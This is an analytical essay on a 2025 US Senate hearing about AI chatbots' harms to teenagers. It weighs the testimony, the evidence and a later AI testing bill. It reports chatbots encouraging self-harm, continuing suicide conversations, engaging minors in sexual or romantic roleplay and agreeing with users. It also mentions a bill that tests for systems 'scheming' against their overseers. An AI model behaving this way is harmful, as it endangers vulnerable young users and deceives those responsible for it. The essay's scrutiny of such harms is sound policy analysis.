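Blumenthal's only question was how anyone could release such a product, and whether they did so on purpose. Torney blamed safeguards that fail and systems built to agree with their users. Prinstein said chatbots learn from the whole internet, including forums that encourage self-harm. Both explained how the chatbots' replies come about, but not whether anyone intended them. The subcommittee would have needed internal documents or sworn testimony from executives to establish intent, and it had neither.

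### Britt, Blackburn and Klobuchar

Katie Britt of Alabama asked Prinstein about the long-term effects of replacing friends with chatbots. He said that adolescent friendships predict health and even salaries decades later, but that research on AI had barely begun. She then asked all five witnesses to name one thing that companies or Congress should do, and Hawley let her run over time so that everyone could answer.

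This was probably the best question of the hearing, since it made witnesses with long lists choose. Only Torney really did, answering "Robust age assurance and no AI companions for minors." Prinstein named four things. Raine called parental controls the bare minimum. He said ChatGPT shut down some politically sensitive conversations, so OpenAI could make it do the same with conversations about suicide. Doe wanted safeguards before release, and Garcia wanted proper age verification.

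Blackburn mostly addressed people who weren't at the hearing. She and Blumenthal had written to Meta in April about reports of sexual conversations between its chatbots and minors. An unnamed Meta spokesman had dismissed the reported use as so manufactured that it was "hypothetical". Blackburn read out her office telephone number twice and told Zuckerberg to call, and the room applauded. In her only question, she invited Torney to discuss social media companies' unwillingness to address these problems, and he replied about Meta. His later written answers suggest that her premise was too broad. In *Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney* (2025), he rated Snap, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as highly cooperative with his group's assessments, and Meta, Character.AI and TikTok as among the least cooperative.

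Klobuchar raised the widest range of issues. Garcia agreed with her that lifelike design makes chatbots more addictive for children, and that parents have a right to know when a conversation shows that a child is in danger. Klobuchar did not ask how much of the conversation parents should see. Two specialists, Torney and Prinstein, addressed this in writing, and both favoured summaries or alerts that would leave a teenager some privacy.

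She asked Raine what ChatGPT should have done when Adam ignored its referrals to a suicide hotline. Raine had written in his statement to the Senate Judiciary Committee that the chatbot referred Adam to the hotline several times, then continued the conversation when he ignored it. He replied that it should not discuss suicide or self-harm with a minor at all, and he questioned why young people needed AI companionship.

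Klobuchar finished with preemption, asking whether anyone thought it was a good idea to stop the states from regulating AI. Garcia and Raine said no, the other three said nothing, and Klobuchar thanked them for a "unanimous end". Torney had already asked Congress to leave the states alone, but the result was predictable because the panel included no defender of preemption.

Welch had no questions, and Hawley took a second turn. He read from Meta's leaked rules on romantic conversations with children and asked Garcia and Doe whether this had happened to their sons. Both boys had used Character.AI. Hawley acknowledged that it was a different company, "but it's the same policy", and Garcia agreed. She could testify to what her son had received, but neither she nor Hawley produced a written Character.AI policy.

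### Thirty-nine questions

The table sorts the senators' questions by purpose. Each turn in which a senator asked a witness something and got an answer counts as one question. If the senator asked several things in that turn, the table sorts it by the first. A question put to several witnesses in turn counts once. The table excludes introductions, challenges to absent companies, and statements that a witness merely agreed with.

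| Purpose | Questions | Who asked | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| To draw out an account of what a witness had lived through or seen | 5 | Hawley 3, Durbin 1, Britt 1 | Hawley to Doe: what was it like to read these messages? |
| To seek a fact or an explanation | 12 | Durbin 4, Hawley 3, Britt 2, Klobuchar 2, Blumenthal 1 | Britt to Prinstein: what is the long-term effect? |
| To seek a remedy, or the reasons for one | 6 | Klobuchar 3, Durbin 2, Britt 1 | Britt to all: what one thing would you change? |
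| To win agreement to a stated view | 16 | Hawley 9, Klobuchar 5, Britt 1, Blackburn 1 | Hawley to Torney: this is deliberate, isn't it? |

Another reader might move three or four of these to a different row, but agreement would still be the most common. Its lead would be larger if the count included statements such as Blumenthal's remark that safeguards aren't really difficult to build, to which Prinstein said yes.

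Some of the leading questions helped. Doe was describing the worst period of her life in front of cameras, and it was considerate of Hawley to supply the facts and let her confirm them. Leading questions are a problem when they ask a witness to endorse a view the witness can't vouch for. Torney agreed that the companies were following a deliberate strategy to hold teenagers' attention, but his tests of how the products behaved can't show what anyone at the companies intended.

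The 12 factual questions were modest. Only Durbin asked for a number, when he had Torney repeat the share of teenagers who had used AI companions (about three in four). Two of the six questions on remedies were about what parents should do. Hawley asked none of the six. He had already decided that families should be able to sue, and said so in closing.

### What nobody asked aloud

No senator asked how a safety test for chatbots should work, although all five witnesses wanted one. Coons, who is not listed as present, asked Torney in writing what stood in the way of independent testing. Torney replied that his group's assessments technically break the terms of service of nearly every major platform they examine. OpenAI's policies prohibited "unsolicited safety testing", and Character.AI's terms prohibited misrepresentation, which is a problem for adult testers who pose as 14-year-olds. Torney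 wanted legal protection for good-faith researchers. He also wanted figures from the companies on how often their filters miss dangerous material or block harmless material, but he did not say how many misses should keep a product off the market.

No one asked how common serious harm is. Torney called the known deaths the tip of the iceberg, and Garcia said her son's case was neither rare nor isolated, but the only figures given on how many teenagers were involved counted those who used chatbots, not those who were harmed. The companies hold much of the data needed for an estimate. In his written answers, Torney asked that they publish user reports and harmful incidents by age group.

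In *Questions for the Record for Mitch Prinstein*, Prinstein (2025) recommended following children over many years, which he called the only way to get from "theory-based predictions" to hard evidence about the effects in adulthood. He had nevertheless told senators to act now, arguing in written testimony published by the Senate Judiciary Committee that decades of research on child development already show where the urgent risks lie. It is reasonable to act on a likely danger before the long studies are done. But that reasoning supports a modest precaution, such as reminding children that they are talking to a machine, much more easily than a ban, and no senator asked him how far he would take it.

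Age verification received little scrutiny at the hearing. Garcia and Torney wanted companies to check ages reliably, while Prinstein complained that companies already collect far too much data about children. These aims are in tension because a website that must keep out under-18s has to check its adult users too, and privacy advocates don't want it to hold their documents or face scans. In written testimony, Torney asked for methods that collect little data and suit the level of risk, and Doe asked for methods that preserve privacy, but neither named a method that does this.

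The possible benefits to teenagers got even less attention. Several people said that AI in general has promise, and Prinstein's written testimony allows that well-designed AI toys might help toddlers learn. But nobody asked whether some lonely teenagers are better off with an AI companion than without one. Keesing and Sunderland (2025) had written the day before, in *Critical Questions for Congress in Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, that many young people find conversations with AI companions at least as satisfying as those with friends. That might be a benefit, a warning sign or both, and Prinstein, a psychologist, could have discussed it.

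Torney rejects as "false and dangerous" the claim that companions can reduce loneliness and provide emotional support, but in a footnote to his statement he cites a paper on the other side of the argument, a Harvard Business School working paper by Julian De Freitas and colleagues titled *AI companions reduce loneliness*. A senator who had read the footnote could have asked him why he rejects the claim. Torney may well be right about teenagers, since a study of loneliness doesn't show that a product is safe for a suicidal 14-year-old.

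The witnesses agreed about nearly everything else, but in writing they also differed over what a chatbot should do when a teenager mentions suicide. Booker asked Doe and Raine in written questions when such conversations should be limited or ended. Raine wrote that they should not take place between minors and ChatGPT, "period". Doe conceded that ending one abruptly could make a person in crisis feel worse. She wanted developers to prevent such conversations from starting, to alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's, and to call in rescuers when someone is in danger. In his written testimony, Torney had dismissed as "false and cynical" the companies' argument that refusing to talk about mental health might do harm. He favoured a refusal that points the teenager to human help.

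Booker also asked whether a ban on forced arbitration would help hold companies accountable in cases involving minors. Doe and Torney said it would. Prinstein said the question was outside his expertise. His restraint was useful, and the hearing needed more of it. For example, at the hearing Klobuchar had asked Garcia, a bereaved mother, to explain why companies let chatbots send children sexual messages.

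### A panel without an opponent

The best argument for holding the hearing this way is that the parents told the Senate things nobody else would have. Arbitration is private, so without Doe the public would not have heard how a company used it against a boy in residential care. Garcia was just as specific about the trade-secret claim, and she described a problem that legislation could fix. To testify, Doe, Garcia and Raine had to recount the worst events of their lives in public.

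Futurism's *Safety Last* described visible tears in the room, and The Public's Radio's *Their teenage sons died by suicide* told Garcia's and Raine's stories to a general audience that week. The senators agreed to a degree rare in Congress. Durbin joked that people seeing him beside Hawley would ask who had got the seating wrong. Hawley and Blumenthal had already worked together on AI since 2023, but the hearing gave them a reason to act on chatbots in particular. Blumenthal said that what the parents described required action separate from the pair's broader framework.

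However, the hearing's conclusion was set before the witnesses testified. *ICYMI* (2025), a release from Senator Josh Hawley's office, says he held the hearing to "expose the growing harms" of chatbots to children. Hawley also entered three outside submissions, none from an AI company, which appear in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Addendum to Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2026).

The absence of an opposing witness mattered most when Hawley turned to OpenAI. That morning Altman had published an article on teenagers' safety, freedom and privacy. The company was planning controls that would let parents block ChatGPT at certain hours, and restrictions on conversations about suicide and self-harm, according to Insurance Journal's *Parents Slam OpenAI, Character.AI Over Safety in Senate Hearing* (2025). Hawley held up the article, read out one of ChatGPT's messages to Adam, and concluded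 that such companies could not be trusted. He may have been right, but he didn't ask Torney, who was sitting in front of him, whether the new restrictions were likely to work. Torney tests these products for a living and had called OpenAI's earlier promise of crisis measures "an important first step" in a written statement.

The hearing had no company witness largely because the companies chose to stay away, but that doesn't explain why it had no independent sceptic. Hawley could have invited a researcher who had found benefits in AI companions, or a privacy specialist to explain what age checks involve. Either witness's opening statement would have taken five minutes.

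## How good the evidence was

Nobody came to the chatbot hearing to dispute the evidence, so readers of the record have to check it themselves. Most of what senators heard came from three families' lawsuits, one organisation's product tests and surveys, a psychologist's reading of the research, and a leaked Meta document. The chat logs were the strongest evidence, while many of the figures were weaker than they sounded.

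The printed record also contains less independent evidence than its size suggests. Torney wrote that real harm was "already documented", but the news stories in his footnote are about the lawsuits brought by Garcia, Raine and Doe. Dawn Hawkins, a child-safety campaigner whose statement Hawley added to the record, retold Garcia's case and the Texas one. Because the same cases appear in several documents, a reader could easily think there were more of them.

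### What the chat logs can show

Chat logs are good evidence of what a chatbot wrote. The companies store the conversations, so they could quickly expose an invented message. If a company claims that its safeguards stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm, one genuine log of the chatbot doing so shows that they sometimes fail. OpenAI later complained that the Raines had quoted their son's chats selectively and without enough context, which is different from calling them fake.

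Selection is still a problem, because families and their lawyers naturally choose the worst messages. In 2024, *The New York Times* described an earlier exchange in which the chatbot told Sewell Setzer not to hurt himself. Garcia's testimony left that out. The exchange doesn't cancel the later messages, but it suggests that the product behaved inconsistently.

It can also be unclear who wrote a message. Character.AI let users edit a character's replies, and in October 2024 the company told CBS News that Sewell had rewritten some of them and had written the most sexually graphic ones himself. The company was defending itself, and outsiders couldn't check its claim. A senator could have asked for the editing history.

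The logs are much weaker evidence of cause. Raine told Hawley that Adam would still be alive if ChatGPT had answered one message differently. He may be right, but nobody can rerun those months without the chatbot. Teenagers may also turn to chatbots because they are already unhappy, in which case heavy use would be partly a symptom. Doe's account is less open to this objection than the others, because she could match her son's first injuries to the date of particular messages.

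Three cases also can't show how often such things happen. The parents were at the hearing because something terrible had happened to their children.

### Two claims from the Raine lawsuit

Raine's claims about 1,275 mentions of suicide and a single week of safety testing appear in the complaint he and his wife filed in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. A complaint contains allegations that the plaintiffs don't have to prove at that stage.

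The Raines counted 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT, which gives the "six times more often" figure. The comparison means less than it seems to, because ChatGPT tends to write much longer messages than its users and so will mention almost any subject more often. The count also doesn't separate messages that encouraged suicide from messages that urged Adam to get help, and OpenAI says ChatGPT urged him to get help more than 100 times.

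Raine's spoken testimony left out a number from the complaint that is more damaging to OpenAI. The family alleges that the company's own moderation software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. If so, OpenAI had the means to notice that Adam was in danger and didn't act.

The testing claim predates the lawsuit. In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI staff had felt pressure to finish testing GPT-4o in a week before its launch that May. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, but admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams. Toner described the same launch to Blumenthal's subcommittee.

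The rushed tests were about catastrophic risks, such as help with weapons. OpenAI has said that outside testers had access to versions of the model from March 2024. Raine's claim has a real basis, but a longer schedule for those tests might not have helped Adam, because they weren't designed to find out how the model would talk to a suicidal teenager over several months.

OpenAI answered the complaint in November 2025 and denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before he used the product, had bypassed its safeguards, and had broken terms that required a parent's consent. It gave the court the full conversations under seal, so the public can't compare them with the family's excerpts.

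Earlier suicidal thoughts weaken the claim that ChatGPT created the danger, but they are a poor excuse for making it worse, since safeguards against suicide exist largely for people who have such thoughts. OpenAI had also admitted, on the day the Raines sued, that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. That admission was stronger evidence for the subcommittee than the count of 1,275, because it went against the company's interest.

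Garcia's case was further along. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, provisionally rejected the free-speech defence and let most of the case go ahead, including product liability claims about the design of the app. But at that stage a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true, so Conway did not rule on what caused Sewell's death. A jury is unlikely to rule on it either, because in January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Texas, Colorado and New York, on terms they did not disclose.

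### One in five conversations

Common Sense Media looked for failures itself rather than waiting for families to find them. It says its testers pose as teenagers who range "from curious to vulnerable to provocative" and sort what they find into recurring patterns with examples. According to *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, they hold both single exchanges and longer conversations, and add standard industry tests. This is a sensible way to discover what can go wrong, but it is not designed to measure how often it does.

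Torney told senators that Meta AI responded appropriately in about one in five conversations about suicide or self-harm. The web version of the assessment, Common Sense Media's *Meta AI*, doesn't include that figure. It also doesn't give the number of accounts or conversations, or explain how the testers decided whether a response was appropriate.

The missing numbers matter because a success rate based on fewer conversations is less certain. If the testers had 20 such conversations and four went well, the underlying success rate could plausibly be from 6% to 44%. If they had 200 and 40 went well, the range would be about 15% to 26%. These ranges are 95% confidence intervals, a standard way to allow for chance. Even a precise rate would apply only to prompts that adults wrote for the test, and teenagers may write differently.

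Scoring is difficult too. In 2025, the clinicians OpenAI asked to judge its models' replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

A tester using the account of a supposed 14-year-old told Meta AI that they were about to kill themselves and received no crisis resources, which is alarming whatever the sample size. *The Washington Post* reviewed the tests and, according to Torney, corroborated many of the results. The evidence shows convincingly that serious failures were easy to produce, but not that four out of five suicidal teenagers who wrote to Meta AI got a bad answer.

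Torney also made Meta's record sound worse than his own organisation had. He wrote that the problem of sexual roleplay with teenage accounts "has not been fixed". In its assessment, his organisation wrote that the problem was not "entirely fixed" and that the system had become much better at filtering sexual content for teenagers. The assessment also lists some minor examples, such as recommending a brand of deodorant, alongside help with planning a suicide.

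Common Sense Media is an advocate as well as a tester. It launched a petition against Meta's companions on the day it published the findings (Common Sense Media, 2025). Torney disclosed in his written answers that it also sponsored a California bill on companion chatbots. It had been a partner of OpenAI, one of Meta's competitors, since January 2024. Torney still criticised ChatGPT, but senators should have heard about the partnership.

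Meta had two business days to respond before publication. At the end of August 2025, it said it was training its chatbots not to discuss suicide, self-harm, eating disorders or romance with teenagers. Torney's team still got harmful replies on 12 September, which proved that the problem remained. Torney didn't say how many attempts the team had made, so it is unclear whether such replies had become rarer.

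Researchers can test chatbots more rigorously. In a study published three weeks before the hearing, Ryan McBain of the research institute RAND and colleagues had 13 clinicians rate the risk of 30 questions about suicide. They then put each question to three chatbots 100 times, which gave them 9,000 responses. This method has its own weakness, since a single question is very different from a months-long conversation, but another team could repeat the study to check the result.

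Companies can test on an even larger scale. eWeek's *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* describes how Meta's contractors used dummy accounts to test rival chatbots. One round, finished in August 2025, involved more than 45,000 prompts.

Meta had also tested a chatbot of its own. Internal results from June 2025, disclosed in a New Mexico court case, showed that it failed 54.8% of the time on suicide and self-harm prompts and 66.8% of the time on child sexual exploitation prompts. Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) reports that the chatbot was never released, so the results don't describe what teenagers were using on Instagram. But they show that Meta had detailed failure rates three months before Torney had to give the Senate an estimate from outside the company.

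Common Sense Media's later tests had more mixed results. In November 2025 it tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, and reported that the companies had improved at preventing suicide but that the chatbots still handled other conditions badly, including eating disorders and psychosis. The full report (2025) describes "missed breadcrumbs", signs of a crisis that a chatbot failed to connect. In a later assessment, the group credited ChatGPT with "meaningful progress" on teen safety but still advised teenagers not to use it for emotional support.

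In March 2026, CNN and the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, released a different kind of test, about violence. Eight of ten chatbots helped testers posing as 13-year-olds plan attacks, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. The investigators said they had collected more than 700 responses, so readers at least knew how much testing the result was based on.

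### Three in four teenagers

The best-known number from the hearing comes from a fairly good survey. Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) reports a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 about AI companions. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, ran it in April and May 2025. NORC drew 719 of the teenagers from a panel built by random sampling and 341 from one that wasn't, then weighted the results, according to EMARKETER's *One-Third of Teens Use AI Companions for Social or Relational Purposes* (2025).

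The survey found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once, and 52% did so a few times a month or more. Torney gave both results in writing. At the hearing he mentioned only the larger one and put it in the present tense, saying that three in four teenagers "are already using AI companions", although the 72% includes teenagers who tried one once and stopped.

The definition was also broad, covering digital friends and characters as well as ChatGPT or Claude if a teenager used them as companions. It excluded homework helpers, yet 46% of respondents said they used companions as a tool or program, while 12% used them for emotional or mental health support and 9% as a friend or best friend, according to CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*. The two smaller groups are the most relevant to what happened to the three boys.

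A later survey suggests that some respondents had interpreted "companion" loosely. In autumn 2025, 64% of teenagers surveyed by the Pew Research Center said they used AI chatbots of any kind. The earlier figure for companions alone was higher, which is odd because companions are a type of chatbot. Some of the difference may come from teenagers who had tried a companion and stopped, but the wording of the questions probably matters too.

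Michigan Public's *Most teens have used AI to flirt and chat* (2025) reported that most teenagers in the same survey still preferred human company, which complicated the case for alarm. Nobody mentioned this when Prinstein told Britt that children were replacing friends with machines.

### Prinstein's research

Many studies support Prinstein's claims that teenagers crave approval and that their friendships predict their health and earnings as adults. But those studies are about people, not AI. Some of the evidence he cites on approval comes from experiments with social media "likes".

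To apply this research to chatbots, Prinstein (2025) has to assume that they take time away from friends. He writes in *Written Testimony of Mitchell J. Prinstein* that an hour with a chatbot is an hour without practising social skills on humans. But the teenager loses that practice only if they would otherwise have spent the hour with someone, rather than on television or video games.

His sources on chatbots are weaker. He supports the claim that chatbots flatter people with an early version of a study that examined the models' replies, not their effects on teenagers. His figure that companions make up over 40% of the AI apps children use comes from an unpublished manuscript. He writes that research on adolescents "consistently" links AI companionship with loneliness and worse mental health, but the footnote cites only one unpublished manuscript, which is about young adults, according to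 its title.

Two of his most alarming statements have particularly weak support. At the hearing, while discussing chatbots in toys, he said that almost half of young children interact with AI every day. In his written testimony, that figure refers to voice assistants, which include smart speakers that play songs or set timers. He also said science had shown that many young people trust AI more than their parents or teachers. The footnote cites two sources whose titles don't mention trust in AI: a study of social media and mental health, and recommendations for parents and early-childhood educators.

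Prinstein acknowledged some of these limits in writing. He said that several of his sources were preliminary and that he had seen no data on how many people use chatbots for therapy. He relied instead on what college students had told him. His testimony is best read as an expert's reasonable prediction, based on what psychologists know about growing up, but people at the hearing tended to treat it as a finding.

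### How claims changed in the room

Several claims became stronger or simpler as people repeated them.

| At the hearing | In the source |
|---|---|
| Torney, when Durbin asked him to repeat the figure: three in four "children" have used AI companions | 72% of teenagers aged 13 to 17 |
| Britt: three in four children use this technology, but only 37% of parents are aware | Two surveys a year apart; the 37% is about generative AI in general, not companions |
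| Blackburn: Meta considered children worth $270 a year | An internal Meta email estimated $270 as the lifetime value of a 13-year-old user |
| Hawley, Durbin and Blackburn: Character.AI offered or suggested $100 | Doe described a contract that capped the company's liability at $100 |
| Hawley: Character.AI had "the same policy" as Meta | The leaked document set rules for Meta's chatbots only |

Blackburn had quoted the $270 figure correctly in January 2024, when she questioned Zuckerberg about it. The mistake weakened her argument, since a lifetime value of $270 makes Meta look even more callous than a yearly one.

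After the hearing, Character.AI told the news site Ars Technica that it had never offered Doe $100 or claimed that its liability in her case was limited to that amount. The first denial fits Doe's written statement, but the second contradicts her testimony that the company had argued for the contract containing the liability cap. Both sides may be describing the same event, because a company that asks an arbitrator to enforce its terms of service is relying on a document that contains the cap, even if it never mentions the cap. The filings would settle the matter, but arbitration is private.

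The Meta document was the best evidence of intent presented at the hearing. Revealed by Reuters on 14 August 2025, it was an internal guide of more than 200 pages to what Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable behaviour when training its chatbots. It allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children and to describe a child's attractiveness. It also barred them from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable, a limit Hawley didn't read out. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *Meta's AI Chatbot* pointed out that the limit did not cover those aged 13 to 17. Common Dreams reported that the standards had also let the chatbots make racist comments.

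Meta said the passages it withdrew were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, but it didn't publish the revised version. Its explanation is hard to accept in full, because Reuters found that the company's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the document. Still, the document is not evidence of how often chatbots gave the replies it permitted.

Hawkins's written statement, printed in the addendum from the Senate Judiciary Committee, gives a misleading figure about Replika, a companion app. She reported that in an analysis of more than 35,000 reviews, 22% described persistent sexual behaviour. The researchers had started with about 35,000 negative reviews and found some 800 relevant to sexual harassment, and the 22% can only be a share of that smaller group. Several web links in her footnotes carry a tag showing that someone had reached them through ChatGPT. The tag is a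 good reason to open the sources, though it doesn't make them wrong, and nobody at the hearing seems to have done so.

### How common serious harm is

The best data on this question came from OpenAI, six weeks after the hearing. In October 2025 the company estimated that each week about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have a conversation that includes explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so that is over a million people. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

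These figures show how many people bring a crisis to ChatGPT, not how many it harms. OpenAI didn't break them down by age, and it warned that such conversations are rare enough to be hard to detect and measure. In a test it wrote and marked itself, OpenAI scored its latest model as behaving properly in 91% of more than 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. Even if the score is right, a 9% failure rate could affect many people, although the test conversations were deliberately harder than most real ones.

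Meta has released less information. In April 2025, after *The Wall Street Journal* tested its chatbots by posing as minors, the company said that sexual content made up 0.02% of their responses to users under 18 over 30 days. Meta didn't say how many responses there were in total. If there were a billion, 200,000 would have contained sexual content.

In the US government's 2024 survey on drug use and health, about 10% of those aged 12 to 17 said they had seriously thought about suicide in the past year. When most teenagers use chatbots, many suicidal teenagers will have used one, even if chatbots had no effect on them. The share was almost 13% in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. This makes it unlikely that chatbots had caused a large rise in suicidal thinking by 2024, but it can't rule out harm to a small number of vulnerable teenagers, because even a few dozen deaths would hardly change national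 statistics.

Milder harm is easier to count. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) reports that 34% of the teenagers in the Common Sense Media survey who used companions had felt uncomfortable with something a chatbot said or did. Nobody mentioned this figure at the hearing, although it was the closest to a harm rate in any of the research cited there. "Uncomfortable" could mean anything from a clumsy joke to a sexual approach, so a follow-up question would have helped.

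### Possible benefits

McBain and colleagues surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 and published the results in *JAMA Network Open* in November 2025. About 13% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous, which is close to the 12% in the Common Sense Media survey. Of those who had, 93% found the advice helpful. People can find bad advice helpful, and they tend to rate a chatbot well if it agrees with them. But the result makes it harder to claim that teenagers get nothing from these conversations.

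In a 2024 study of about 1,000 students who used Replika, 3% said without prompting that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The study had no comparison group, and all the participants had chosen to use the app. The parents' testimony is the same kind of evidence but supports the opposite conclusion, so a senator who accepts one as proof has no good reason to ignore the other.

The experiments are on adults. De Freitas and colleagues, whose loneliness study Torney cited in his footnote, found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, but they measured short-term effects. In 2025 researchers at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 adults for four weeks and found that those who used a chatbot most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with people. Participants chose how much to use it, so lonelier people may simply have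 used it more.

Neither study is enough to decide what the law should be for 14-year-olds. Banning AI companions for minors could protect some teenagers and take away something that others find useful, and nobody at the hearing had evidence of how large either group is. Requiring crisis safeguards is much easier to justify. That case doesn't depend on how the benefits compare with the harms, since a lonely teenager who enjoys talking to a chatbot loses very little if it responds properly to a threat of suicide.

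## Questions about safety testing: who tests, when, and who may stop a release

All five witnesses at the chatbot hearing wanted testing before release, and Altman had also asked for it in 2023. But "testing before release" can mean that the company has to test its own product, that someone outside the company has to check it, or that someone has the power to keep an unsafe product off the market. Senators often switched between these meanings, which makes it easy for a company to give an answer that is true but doesn't address the senator's concern.

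OpenAI and outside testers both examined GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine used, before its launch, but no outsider could have stopped the launch. In 2024, Hawley read Toner a promise by Altman that covered the company's own tests and its use of outside experts, but not what would happen if the experts objected.

The power to block a release also works only if someone is willing to enforce it. The joint safety board that Toner described did not stop Microsoft from releasing GPT-4 in India.

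### What the parents and Torney asked for

The parents' requests in September 2025 differed in the same way. Raine wanted mandatory testing, Garcia also wanted companies to publish their own research, and Doe wanted outside certification.

Doe's call for certification came closest to asking for a power to block releases. Certification only keeps a product off the market if the company can't sell it without a certificate. No senator at the hearing asked her who should issue the certificate or what a chatbot would have to do to earn one.

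Coons addressed the practical problems more directly in his written questions to Torney, whose organisation tests chatbots without the companies' permission. Torney replied in *Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney, Common Sense Media* (2025) that the companies' terms of service hinder this testing. Meta's terms forbid users to override its safety filters, so a tester can't check whether the filters work without breaking the rules. Google bans "misleading activities", which could include an adult posing as a 14-year-old. Torney accepted that companies might not enforce such terms against a child-safety charity, but a company could still threaten to sue or close the testers' accounts halfway through an assessment.

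He asked Congress to protect good-faith testers from lawsuits for violating terms of service and from liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. He also wanted a ban on retaliating against them by suspending their accounts or suing.

That would help outsiders test products already on sale. They need the company's cooperation to test a model earlier, so Torney asked for access to major models before release and for independent audits before a company launches features for young people. As a comparison, he wrote that drug companies can't declare their own medicines safe, and that carmakers can't decide whether their vehicles meet safety standards without independent crash tests.

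The comparison with cars is partly wrong, because American carmakers certify their own vehicles. The federal regulator doesn't approve a model before it goes on sale, but it tests some cars afterwards and can order recalls. A chatbot law based on drug regulation would let the government block a product before release, while one based on car regulation would let the company launch first and answer for defects later. An audit before launch could fit into either system, depending on whether a company that fails may launch anyway.

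### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

On 29 September 2025, 13 days after the chatbot hearing, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938; U.S. Senate, 2025). The bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days to start a programme to test the most advanced AI systems.

The bill applies to any system whose developer used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) to train it. Hawley and Blumenthal chose the threshold that Altman had called the easiest to set, and it lets a company know in advance whether the law applies. But developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation, so a fixed threshold covers fewer capable models over time. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after Congress passed a resolution approving it.

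Developers of these systems would have to take part in the programme and hand over whatever the department needed on request. That could include:

- the system's code;
- the data used to train it;
- its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which are enough for somebody else to run a copy;
- the software through which people use it;
- details of its design and training.

Nobody could release a system without meeting these duties. The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit in the text.

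The department would test for what the bill calls adverse AI incidents. These include loss of control, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary or terrorists, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming", meaning that a system deceives the people in charge of it. The list also includes a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. Testing a single model can show whether it helps somebody attack a power station, but not what it does to wages.

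The list doesn't include harm to children. Some of that harm might count as loss of control, which the bill defines broadly enough to cover any system that departs from its designers' rules. A chatbot that encouraged self-harm against its maker's instructions would count, but a Meta chatbot that had a romantic conversation with a child probably wouldn't, because the company's leaked standards allowed it. The bill continues the focus on catastrophic risk that Amodei and Altman had encouraged in 2023, and does little for the families who had testified two weeks earlier.

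### One model's path through the programme

Suppose a company decides to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the threshold. Its duties begin before training starts, because the definition of a developer includes anyone who takes steps to start such a training run. The Department of Energy asks for the weights and the training data, and the company sends them.

The department's testers then try to get round the model's safeguards. The bill requires them to use red teams (people who act as attackers) as skilled as sophisticated criminals or spies. Where feasible, the department also arranges classified assessments by independent outsiders. The company then receives a formal report on the risks. The report might conclude, for example, that the model hides some of its abilities from testers and could help somebody shut down an electricity grid.

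The company could release the model the next day. The bill sets no passing score, and it bans release only if the developer didn't take part in the testing. The department can recommend ways to contain the danger and can tell Congress about it, but it can't order the company to fix the model or delay the release. The bill also doesn't define taking part or set a deadline for the tests, so a developer that had sent everything the department asked for could argue that it was free to launch while testing continued.

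If the company refuses to hand over the weights, it owes at least $1 million for each day it refuses, and releasing the model becomes illegal. If a court imposed only the minimum, a year of refusal would cost $365 million, which a very large developer might consider worth paying to keep its most valuable property.

The bill would punish a company for withholding a model from the testing programme, even a safe one, but not for releasing a dangerous model after cooperating. This fits the programme's stated purpose, which is to give Congress evidence before it regulates. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on standards, certification and licensing. Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed a licensing regime outright in 2023, whereas this bill makes licensing a subject for the plan. The department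 would also have to develop options, "including potential nationalization", for AI that seems likely to exceed human abilities across most tasks and escape human control. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

### Objections to the bill

The bill provides no new money, as *Review* (2025), a Chemical Facility Security News blog post, pointed out soon after the bill was introduced. Congress often creates a programme in one law and funds it in another, so it could fund this one later. Until then, the department would have to take staff and computers from other work.

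The cost to companies is a weaker objection because the threshold exempts nearly all of them. An H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, performs about 400 trillion useful operations a second in training. At $2 an hour per chip, 10^26 operations would cost roughly $140 million. Newer chips lower that figure, but a developer with the money for such a training run can also afford to answer the department's questions.

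Chemical Facility Security News also objected that the duty to provide information, backed by fines, was regulation in practice and would certainly lead to more. That seems right, especially since the bill requires a plan on licensing. Whether this counts against the bill depends on whether one thinks Congress should eventually regulate these systems.

The department would hold copies of the most valuable models in the country, which would make it an obvious target for foreign spies. But it also runs the laboratories that design nuclear weapons and has kept dangerous secrets for decades, and Saunders's testimony about OpenAI's security suggests that a company's own servers were not always safer. A second problem is that the public might never learn that a chatbot on their phones had done badly in testing, because the testing is classified and the bill requires reports to the developers and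 to Congress but not publication.

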